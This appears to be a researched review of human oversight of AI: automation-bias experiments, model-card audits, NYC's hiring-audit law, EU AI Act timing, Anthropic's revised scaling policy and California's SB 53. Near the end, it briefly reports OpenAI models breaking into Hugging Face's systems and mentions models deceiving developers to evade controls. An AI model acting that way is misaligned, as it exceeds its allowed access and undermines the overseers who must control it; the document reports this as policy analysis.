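Experience helps people catch AI errors, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to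 45.5%.

Even the most experienced group missed the error in more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. The system was imaginary, and its error rate of 30% was high. Users would soon stop trusting a real system that was wrong that often, and they would have less reason to check for errors in one that made far fewer.

### When people reject good advice

People can also rely on AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that giving professional radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgments. When a radiologist and an AI have looked at the same scan, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

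Both mistakes can occur together. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, ran the study with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had already added up numbers or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

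A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received them from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers explained the difference and warned those given the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. On their own they had tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, but bias by nationality did not decrease. The generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians.

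Yet the professionals often overrode the AI. Even when its overall grade was two points higher for one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by following every recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice. But the professionals did not override the AI selectively enough to remove the discrimination.

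In this experiment, unlike the others, the professionals had a financial reason to accept discriminatory advice, because the generic AI predicted applicants' performance more accurately than the fair one. Real employers can create the same conflict between pay and fairness. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, this is a problem of intentions, so getting better at spotting errors would not solve it. The participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI and for feedback on how their decisions turned out, which many reviewers never get.

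### More time and outside sources

Reviewers might do better if they had time to investigate. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The two-choice questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants saw an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right; its answers were correct 75% of the time.

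Doing research made participants more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. The likely reason is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Participants who confirmed some of the many claims in a long answer may have concluded that all of it was correct. Their final accuracy was 73% to 74%, about the same as the model's.

A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers, while two others scored lower than almost everybody. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern suggests that seeing the answer first moves reviewers' scores closer to the model's, which helps the weakest reviewers and holds back the best.

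Recchia and colleagues also summarise an analysis of 106 earlier experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. If this pattern holds, review adds least to accuracy in the tasks where AI has improved most. But these experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and the more recent ones showed no overall effect.

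### Remedies that researchers have tested

One way to counter automation bias is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. Researchers call this and similar techniques "cognitive forcing". According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), cognitive forcing reduces automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But the paper also cites a study in which three forcing designs all failed when 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. The designs did especially badly with participants who dislike effortful thinking.

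Chanda's physicians and Recchia's freelancers also had to record their own view before seeing the AI's, and many still moved to a wrong answer. Neither study had a group that skipped this step, so it may have helped somewhat, but it clearly didn't solve the problem. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which the most effective designs were often the ones people found most frustrating. Companies that sell AI tools therefore have little incentive to add them, and busy employees have good reason to switch them off.

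Explanations help people catch AI errors when they make the answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. A reader can check the end date of a contract in seconds if the AI points to the clause. But if the AI explains why a diagnosis is plausible, the reader has to diagnose the patient again to judge the explanation.

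Explanations that do not make checking easier can backfire. Chanda and colleagues cite research in which heatmaps, which highlight the parts of a scan that influenced an AI, made radiologists defer more quickly to the AI's diagnoses, whether or not they were correct. Having the AI admit doubt is more promising. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people rely less on wrong answers that begin with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", although the exact wording matters. This could help only with errors where the system expresses doubt.

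**Arguments for both answers.** Recchia and colleagues ran another experiment in which 192 people each questioned an older OpenAI model about four difficult questions, one of which the model had answered incorrectly. Half of the participants first read arguments, written by the model, for both possible answers. These participants were more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong. Overall, they scored 73%, compared with 69% for the other participants, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 75%.

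The result for wrong answers came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. Many of the people who recognized a wrong answer had got the model to contradict itself. That tactic would fail with a system that repeated the same mistake every time it was questioned.

In the experiment with 106 freelancers, half received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check GPT-4's answer. The list did not improve their accuracy, and those who received it did slightly worse in the first of two waves. This may be because the list was poor, since experts thought only about 40% of the questions would send a non-expert in a useful direction.

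Bonuses made little visible difference. In the second wave, the freelancers could earn $15 for nearly every correct answer, and online research still made them more confident in the model's wrong answers. The researchers did not assign this bonus at random, so the comparison between waves is weak. In the experiment with 192 participants, researchers randomly varied whether people knew about a £6 bonus for questioning the model well, and knowing about it had no significant effect on accuracy. The contracting paradox cannot explain this result, because it predicts that rewards for accuracy fail when errors are rare, and here the model was wrong a quarter of the time. The participants may have been willing to check the model's answers but unable to.

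**Training and warnings.** The trial in Pakistan shows that general training in AI leaves physicians vulnerable to its errors, and in the Joint Research Centre's experiment a specific warning about discrimination did not make people less likely to follow the AI. Training focused on oversight might work better. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* says that Megalokonomou's team is developing a course to show teachers when their own judgement is likely to fail, but has no results yet.

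**Planted errors.** Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers for each planted error they correct. Anthropic also planted an error, the swapped command, but used it to measure vigilance and did not test whether planting more errors would improve it. An employer could measure its own reviewers the same way to learn their catch rate, at least for the kind of error it planted.

**A second opinion from other models.** The clearest success came from a trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The 72 participants, again physicians with AI training, assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious errors inserted by the researchers. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each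 case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic light. Three models from different families produced the ratings for each case.

Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be substantial or quite small. The trial tested both cues together, so it is unclear which one helped. If the traffic light helped, the physicians may have become better at deciding when to look closely, or they may just have deferred to three more systems. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to include cases in which the light is green but the recommendation is wrong.

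## Audits and experiments on documentation

Far more studies have examined whether developers write documentation than whether they keep it current or whether readers act on it, probably because researchers can count published documents without watching anyone use them.

### What developers publish

The most detailed audit is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities launched in 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as the ones behind chatbots, that developers can adapt to many tasks. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four indicators concern the data, computing power and other resources that go into a model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern what happens after release. Two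 researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. The average score was 40.7 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The 2024 average was 58, but the two figures are hard to compare because the researchers changed the test. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the rest were modified. Several became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model for.

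The set of companies also changed. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22, while the nine companies that appeared in both editions averaged 49, so the newcomers lowered the 2025 average by more than eight points. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when the researchers contacted them also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers compiled six reports themselves, mostly from public sources, and those companies scored about half as high as the ones that submitted their own. Part of that gap exists because outsiders could not have found some of the information.

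Some companies did become less open. Seven of the nine returning companies scored lower, and several stopped publishing facts they had published a year earlier. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 had described how the company detects and bans users who break its rules, but the card for its later model o3 contained much less about enforcement. The other two companies, Writer and IBM, gained 16 and 31 points on the stricter test. As of July 2026, the project's website still presented the December 2025 edition as the latest.

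Disclosure varies widely by subject:

| Subject | Average share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| Protections for those who build on or use the model | 75% |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% |
| Monitoring after release | 43% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Impact (who uses the model, and in which products) | 29% |
| Amount and type of use | 25% |
| Properties of the training data | 15% |

All 13 companies list the uses they prohibit, but none gives detailed statistics on how much people use its main model. They disclose even less about training data, over which they face copyright lawsuits. Google argues that precise figures on computing power could help competitors and attackers. The missing information on use is arguably the bigger problem for preventing incidents, because a regulator cannot look for failures in hospitals or schools if it does not know that the model is running there.

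Sometimes even the developer lacks this information. IBM and Writer report that their business customers do not tell them enough about how they use the models. Wan and colleagues give a point to a company that admits such a gap and names the party that holds the information, so a high score does not always mean the information is public.

Companies also publish test results on capabilities more often than on risks or safety measures. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time, and only three published evidence of how well their safety measures work. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good capability results sell a product, while risk results could be used in a lawsuit. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) compared ethical guidelines with earlier studies and ten model cards,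 and found that developers similarly emphasized capability and reliability but tended to overlook explainability, user autonomy and fairness.

Companies seem to document more when somebody with influence asks them to. The three top scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which have reason to demand details because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. The index itself also has an effect, since the average score rose by almost 10 points after companies saw their first scores and responded with corrections and new information.

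A completeness score depends heavily on the checklist, however. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used language models to find and grade public documentation for 50 models, and gave 45% of the weight to safety evaluations and critical risks. xAI, joint last in the Stanford index, was among the leaders with about 80%. The Atlas covers newer models, so xAI may have improved its documentation, but the Stanford index also has many indicators on data, computing power and company organisation that count for little or nothing in the Atlas. Neither project tests whether what companies disclose is true.

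Model cards have become common on Hugging Face, a platform where thousands of smaller developers share their models. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found cards for about 43% of nearly 75,000 models in October 2022. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) later found them for 67% of 1.86 million models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found them for all but two of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026.

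The sections most relevant to safety are often missing or thin. In the 2022 sample, 74% of cards described the model's training, but only 17% had a section on limitations and 15% a section on evaluation. Even among the 100 most popular models, only 39% of cards covered limitations. Chae and colleagues found safety-specific fields in 75% of their more recent sample, but the content was often a general disclaimer, such as a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", and did not describe how the model had failed in tests. A warning that applies equally to two models does not help a hospital choose between them.

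Within the top 500, Chae and colleagues found that download counts barely predicted how many safety-related terms a card contained. The developer's identity was a much better predictor.

### Whether documents keep up with the models

Developers make many of the models on Hugging Face by fine-tuning existing ones, which means training them further on new data. Laufer and colleagues traced which models were derived from which and compared their model cards. On average, a derived model's card was about half as long as its parent's, or roughly 5,000 characters shorter. About 30% of derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

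Length is a crude measure, since a short card can refer the reader to the parent model's card. Automation can also help. Liang and colleagues found that software tools had apparently written 85% of the few sections on environmental impact, which many developers would otherwise have left out. But a tool that records the settings of a training run doesn't identify the new model's errors, and the parent model's test results may no longer hold after fine-tuning.

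Model cards can also omit a model's history. Some developers train a model on text generated by another model, and Chae and colleagues report that cards rarely disclose such influences in a standard form. Users then cannot tell where the model's safety behaviour comes from or which other model's faults it might share.

Licence terms can also get lost when developers modify a model and pass it on. Laufer and colleagues compared licences across about 320,000 pairs of parent and derived models and found that the licences differed in 15% of them. Most changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones. For example, the licence for Google's Gemma models prohibits certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the licence. When developers of derived models changed it, they most often switched to the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, neither of which contains those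 terms. Someone who reads only the derived model's licence would not learn about the original restrictions.

This evidence compares different models at one point in time, so it cannot show whether developers update a model's card when they change the model. Mamirov and colleagues write that developers rarely do, even after major changes to a model's capabilities or safety measures. That is plausible, but the paper does not measure it. To measure it, researchers would have to compare when each model and its card changed.

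The Stanford index offers some indirect evidence. All 13 companies publish a log of changes to their models, but six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, do not disclose how they number and retire versions. A customer of one of these six may struggle to tell which document describes the version it is running. Comparing documents is also laborious. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in the documentation they studied, including 97 for information about how to use a model.

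Documentation can also arrive late or not at all. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Google significantly delayed the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, and British lawmakers questioned the company about its public commitments to release them. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Even a thorough model card cannot inform people who adopted the model before the card appeared. The Gemini case also shows that a developer can release a model before meeting a voluntary commitment to document it.

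Documents may be easier to keep current if engineers write them in the same place as the code. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) reports a controlled test of DocML, a tool that links a model card to the notebook where an engineer combines code with written notes. Participants without DocML spent considerable time comparing their notes with the card. Those with it avoided inconsistencies between the notes and the card, with two exceptions, and the sections they added were more often about ethical considerations and the context of the problem. The test covered people who write documentation, so it doesn't show whether readers benefited.

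### Whether readers act differently

The experiments on readers are few and fairly old. In 2018, researchers proposed datasheets, which describe datasets the way model cards describe models. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether a datasheet helps engineers notice ethical problems in unfamiliar data.

Boyd gave 23 people who work with machine learning, eight of them students, a facial recognition task with several built-in ethical problems. Only some received a datasheet with the data. Participants thought aloud during sessions of about an hour, so that Boyd could record when they first raised an ethical concern and what information they used to think it through. Boyd avoided asking about their race or gender, partly because the question could have hinted at what the study was about.

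Participants with a datasheet noticed ethical issues earlier and more often than those without one. They also relied on it heavily to work out exactly what was wrong. This is the best evidence that documentation can affect how people think about a system, although the sample was small and the task was simulated.

The form of the datasheet may explain part of the effect. One of its standard questions is whether anything about the data could lead to unfair treatment of individuals or groups, which alerts an engineer to the issue. Prompting people in this way is one of the purposes of a datasheet, but the result may not carry over to a model card that has no section on limitations, like most of those on Hugging Face in 2022. Boyd also handed the document to the participants, whereas an engineer at work has to find it and decide to read it. Even an engineer who notices a problem may still use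 the data.

Liang and colleagues ran the second experiment in November 2022, on Hugging Face itself. They chose 42 popular models that had either no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee, who was also one of the paper's authors, wrote a detailed card for each, which took about 40 minutes and came to roughly 600 words on average. The team uploaded 26 cards in one week and 16 in the next. They then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models without detailed cards as a control group:

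effect of the card = change in downloads with a new card − change in downloads without one

In the second batch, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the control group. In the first and larger batch, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the control group, so the cards made no visible difference.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, because people download fewer models then. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and should have affected the control group as well. With so few models, much of the 29% could be due to chance or to a handful of models that became popular for other reasons. Liang and colleagues themselves call for larger randomised studies.

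Even a clear rise in downloads would be weak evidence about safety, because a good model card should lead some people not to use the model. For example, a children's hospital might decide against downloading a tool after reading that the developer tested it only on adults. More downloads could mean that suitable users had found a model they would have overlooked, or that the card had promoted the model to unsuitable users too. The experiment did not record who downloaded the models or what they did with them.

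More recent work has mostly returned to examining what the cards contain. The closest to a new test on readers is a trial by Qazi and colleagues, in which physicians saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, a typical item in a model card, while they made a decision. The physicians reasoned better, but the improvement may have come entirely from the traffic-light ratings shown alongside the accuracy figure.

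### The missing link to incidents

None of these studies measured incidents. The audits measured how complete the documents were, Boyd measured what readers paid attention to, and the Hugging Face experiment measured how many people downloaded a model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that incident reports are increasing and that transparency declined in 2025. These trends do not show that one caused the other, since wider use of AI and more thorough reporting would both raise the number of reported incidents whatever companies disclosed.

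An experiment that counted incidents would have to be very large. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of deployments lead to a recorded incident and that a good model card would halve that rate. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 4,700 deployments with the card and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The group with cards alone would be more than a hundred times the number of models that received new cards in the Hugging Face experiment.

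A much smaller study could test whether a warning changes buyers' decisions before any harm occurs. Researchers could give some prospective buyers a card that clearly rules out their intended use, give others a card without that warning, and count how many in each group go ahead.

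## Field studies of compliance with AI rules

The EU's main duties for high-risk AI do not apply yet, so researchers cannot study whether people follow them. The most detailed evidence on compliance comes from a much narrower law, New York City's rule on hiring software.

### The timetable of the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the EU adopted it in June 2024. According to the law firm CMS, the Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to follow on 2 August 2026.

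Six days before that date, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force. It moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission had published the wider package on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the amendment as the first formal set of changes to the Act. The first high-risk duties will now start more than six years after the Commission proposed them.

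AI systems changed a great deal in the meantime. When Anthropic wrote its first safety framework in September 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces. By February 2026, as Anthropic (2026) noted when it replaced that framework, they could browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks on their own. By mid-September, when the high-risk duties were still more than a year away, OpenAI had released its Astra models, the subject of Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026).

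The case for the delay is practical. CMS reports that technical standards and official guidance were late and that national authorities were slow to form. A company cannot be sure how to comply without standards, and nobody checks its compliance until an authority exists. Enforcing the duties on time might have produced a lot of hurried paperwork.

However, the delay leaves people harmed by high-risk systems before December 2027 without the protection the Act was meant to provide. It also rewards companies that did not prepare and makes the next deadline less credible. The rules may also be outdated by the time they apply, as The Regulatory Review warned in 2025.

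The EU can move faster when a rule is simple. The same amendment bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about a year after the Commission published its package. Such a ban probably needs fewer technical standards than a duty to test and document a system.

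Delaying a law helps only if authorities use the time to prepare, and New York's experience is discouraging. The city twice postponed its hiring law. Two years after enforcement began, the head of the agency that enforces it told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources for the task (Mayuga, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

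### What New York's hiring law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that scores, ranks or classifies people for hiring or promotion. The city passed it in late 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024).

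An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The auditor compares how people of different sexes and races fare. For a tool that decides who advances, the main measure is:

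impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 60 of 200 men (30%) and 36 of 150 women (24%), the impact ratio for women is 0.8. That is the threshold in the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can keep using it under this law if the employer publishes the number, though other discrimination laws still apply. The law relies on publicity. Applicants can avoid employers with biased tools, and employers who dislike the attention can demand better ones.

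### The search for audits at 391 employers

Wright and colleagues tested whether an applicant could find employers' audit reports and notices to candidates. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted notices. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had published both.

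The 5% figure may be too high for employers in general, because the researchers' sampling list included employers from a pilot study that had collected published audits. The count of notices may be too low, because the students did not apply for jobs and so could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The sample also leans towards companies that hire Cornell graduates.

Researchers cannot calculate a compliance rate from these figures without knowing how many of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers. The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 employers used such a tool, but only 9% if 200 did.

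Nobody outside the companies knows which is closer, because each company largely decides whether the law applies to it. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies can therefore use identical software and have different duties. A company that gives the software's ranking and a recruiter's interview equal weight can conclude that it needs no audit.

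The exemption is based on the assumption that human judgement makes up for flaws in the software. Green criticised the same assumption in policies that require human oversight. The exemption also lets an employer avoid the documentation by exaggerating its recruiters' role.

Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because a missing audit cannot show that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, may have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit that it chose not to publish, or published somewhere the students did not look. When the researchers contacted employers, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, which is one case of the law changing a company's practice.

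### Reasons to hide a bad audit

Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected from published audits, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many, if not most, of the tools on the market violate that rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it.

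An employer has a fairly strong reason to hide an audit that finds a ratio below 0.8, because publishing it could create evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. At $1,500 a day, the fine for a single continuing violation is at most $547,500 a year, which may be less than a federal case would cost. A lawyer could reasonably advise a client that hiding the audit is safer. Wright and colleagues cannot prove that hidden audits explain the good results, but this explanation fits both the results and the auditors' accounts.

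Even the audits that employers publish can miss bias. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching and analysed all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. More than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report, though the law doesn't cover all such software.

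Gerchick and colleagues identify missing demographic data as one weakness. Suppose 100 men and 100 women state their sex, and a tool advances 50 of the men and 45 of the women, for an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 40 applicants leave the question blank. If all 40 are women and the tool advances only eight of them, women's true selection rate is 53 out of 140 and the ratio drops to 0.76. The researchers show that many of the audited tools could violate the four-fifths rule once applicants with missing data are included.

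Some employers and auditors also overwrote old audits by posting each new one at the same web address, so the researchers had to make their own permanent copies. Without copies, nobody outside the company could tell whether a tool had become more or less biased from one year to the next.

### The state's audit of enforcement

Enforcement depends mainly on complaints, which the city can easily miss. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement. When the auditors called the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises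 Improvements*, a summary from a firm that advises employers on bias audits, reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

The agency had told the city council in June 2025 that it had not received many complaints. Given the hotline results, a low number of complaints is very weak evidence of how many employers comply. Most applicants also have no way of knowing that an employer used a covered tool, so they would not know to complain.

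The agency had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, such as with the independence of the companies' auditors and the data they used. Nobody has ruled on whether these are breaches, but the gap suggests that the agency missed most of what a closer reader would question.

The agency took the 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. An employer that had posted nothing was therefore less likely to attract attention.

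Sources disagree about whether the agency could have gone further. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, while the state's auditors concluded that it may do so and rarely does. The agency's reply supports the auditors' reading, because it attributed its reliance on complaints to a lack of resources rather than a lack of power. The agency accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding breaches without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had found.

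Enforcement may have improved since. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes an agency with a larger budget and staff, a new research division, and a new commissioner who has a record of aggressive enforcement. It lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools.

### Whether the hiring law reduced discrimination

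Even if every employer complied with the law, that would show only that they had published their impact ratios. Wright and colleagues argue that people should judge the law by whether it reduces discrimination, but that its design prevents anyone from finding out. For example, recruiters at the employer that stopped using automated tools in New York can still discriminate against applicants there, and no law requires the employer to publish impact ratios for their decisions.

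A better test would compare hiring at New York employers before and after July 2023 with hiring at similar employers in cities without such a law. Researchers would need to know each employer's hires by race and sex and whether it used automated tools. Otherwise, including employers that don't use the tools could hide any effect on those that do. A requirement to register every hiring tool, whatever weight the employer gives it, would show which employers use them and make compliance measurable.

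### Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment

Developers can also rewrite their own safety frameworks, as Anthropic has done. The original version of its Responsible Scaling Policy made "if-then" commitments to have stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, such as helping people create biological weapons. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level.

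Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic gave several reasons. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the thresholds proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials have a pacing problem even within a single company, because more powerful models are available before they finish.

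Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic expected, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for more capable models. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cited, the highest level of protection against model theft is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. An Anthropic executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

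In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outside observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any such promise by an AI company worthless.

That conclusion is too strong, although the critics have a point. Anthropic says the earlier policy pushed it to develop classifiers that block dangerous content about chemical and biological weapons, and it activated the stricter set of safeguards in May 2025. If the company's own account is right, the policy changed its behaviour while the cost was moderate. Some competitors introduced similar classifiers, which Anthropic sees as a sign of its influence, but it could also mean that companies would have built them anyway. The pause pledge, by contrast, would have mattered most when keeping it was very expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it before reaching that point.

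Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. A compliance study would then have found that the company met all its commitments.

Anthropic has replaced the pledge with a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls nonbinding and grades itself, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Independent experts must review these reports in certain circumstances, but Anthropic said in February that its models at the time did not yet require such a review. The policy has continued to change, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Anyone assessing whether Anthropic followed its policy has to check which version applied at the time.

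Outsiders also have little to check it against because, as the Stanford transparency index found, few developers publish evidence of how well their safety measures work.

### California's SB 53 in practice

California's SB 53 turns some of these voluntary practices into legal duties. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to McGuireWoods (2025).

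The public cannot yet see how many incidents developers have reported to California. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), and the state will not publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. Some secrecy is justified because a detailed report could help an attacker. But a hospital or another developer that might be vulnerable to the same failure will not learn about it from the public summary for months, and the summary may not include enough detail to be useful.

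The summary will also leave out many AI incidents, because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. According to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), theft of a model or loss of control over one counts if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The OECD's definition of an AI incident, however, includes events that only damage property.

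In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face. California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the attack, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, considers the outcome a mistake. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. A stricter law would also bind OpenAI's competitors, which makes the request less surprising.

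New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Any state that copies California's definition will miss the same kinds of incident.

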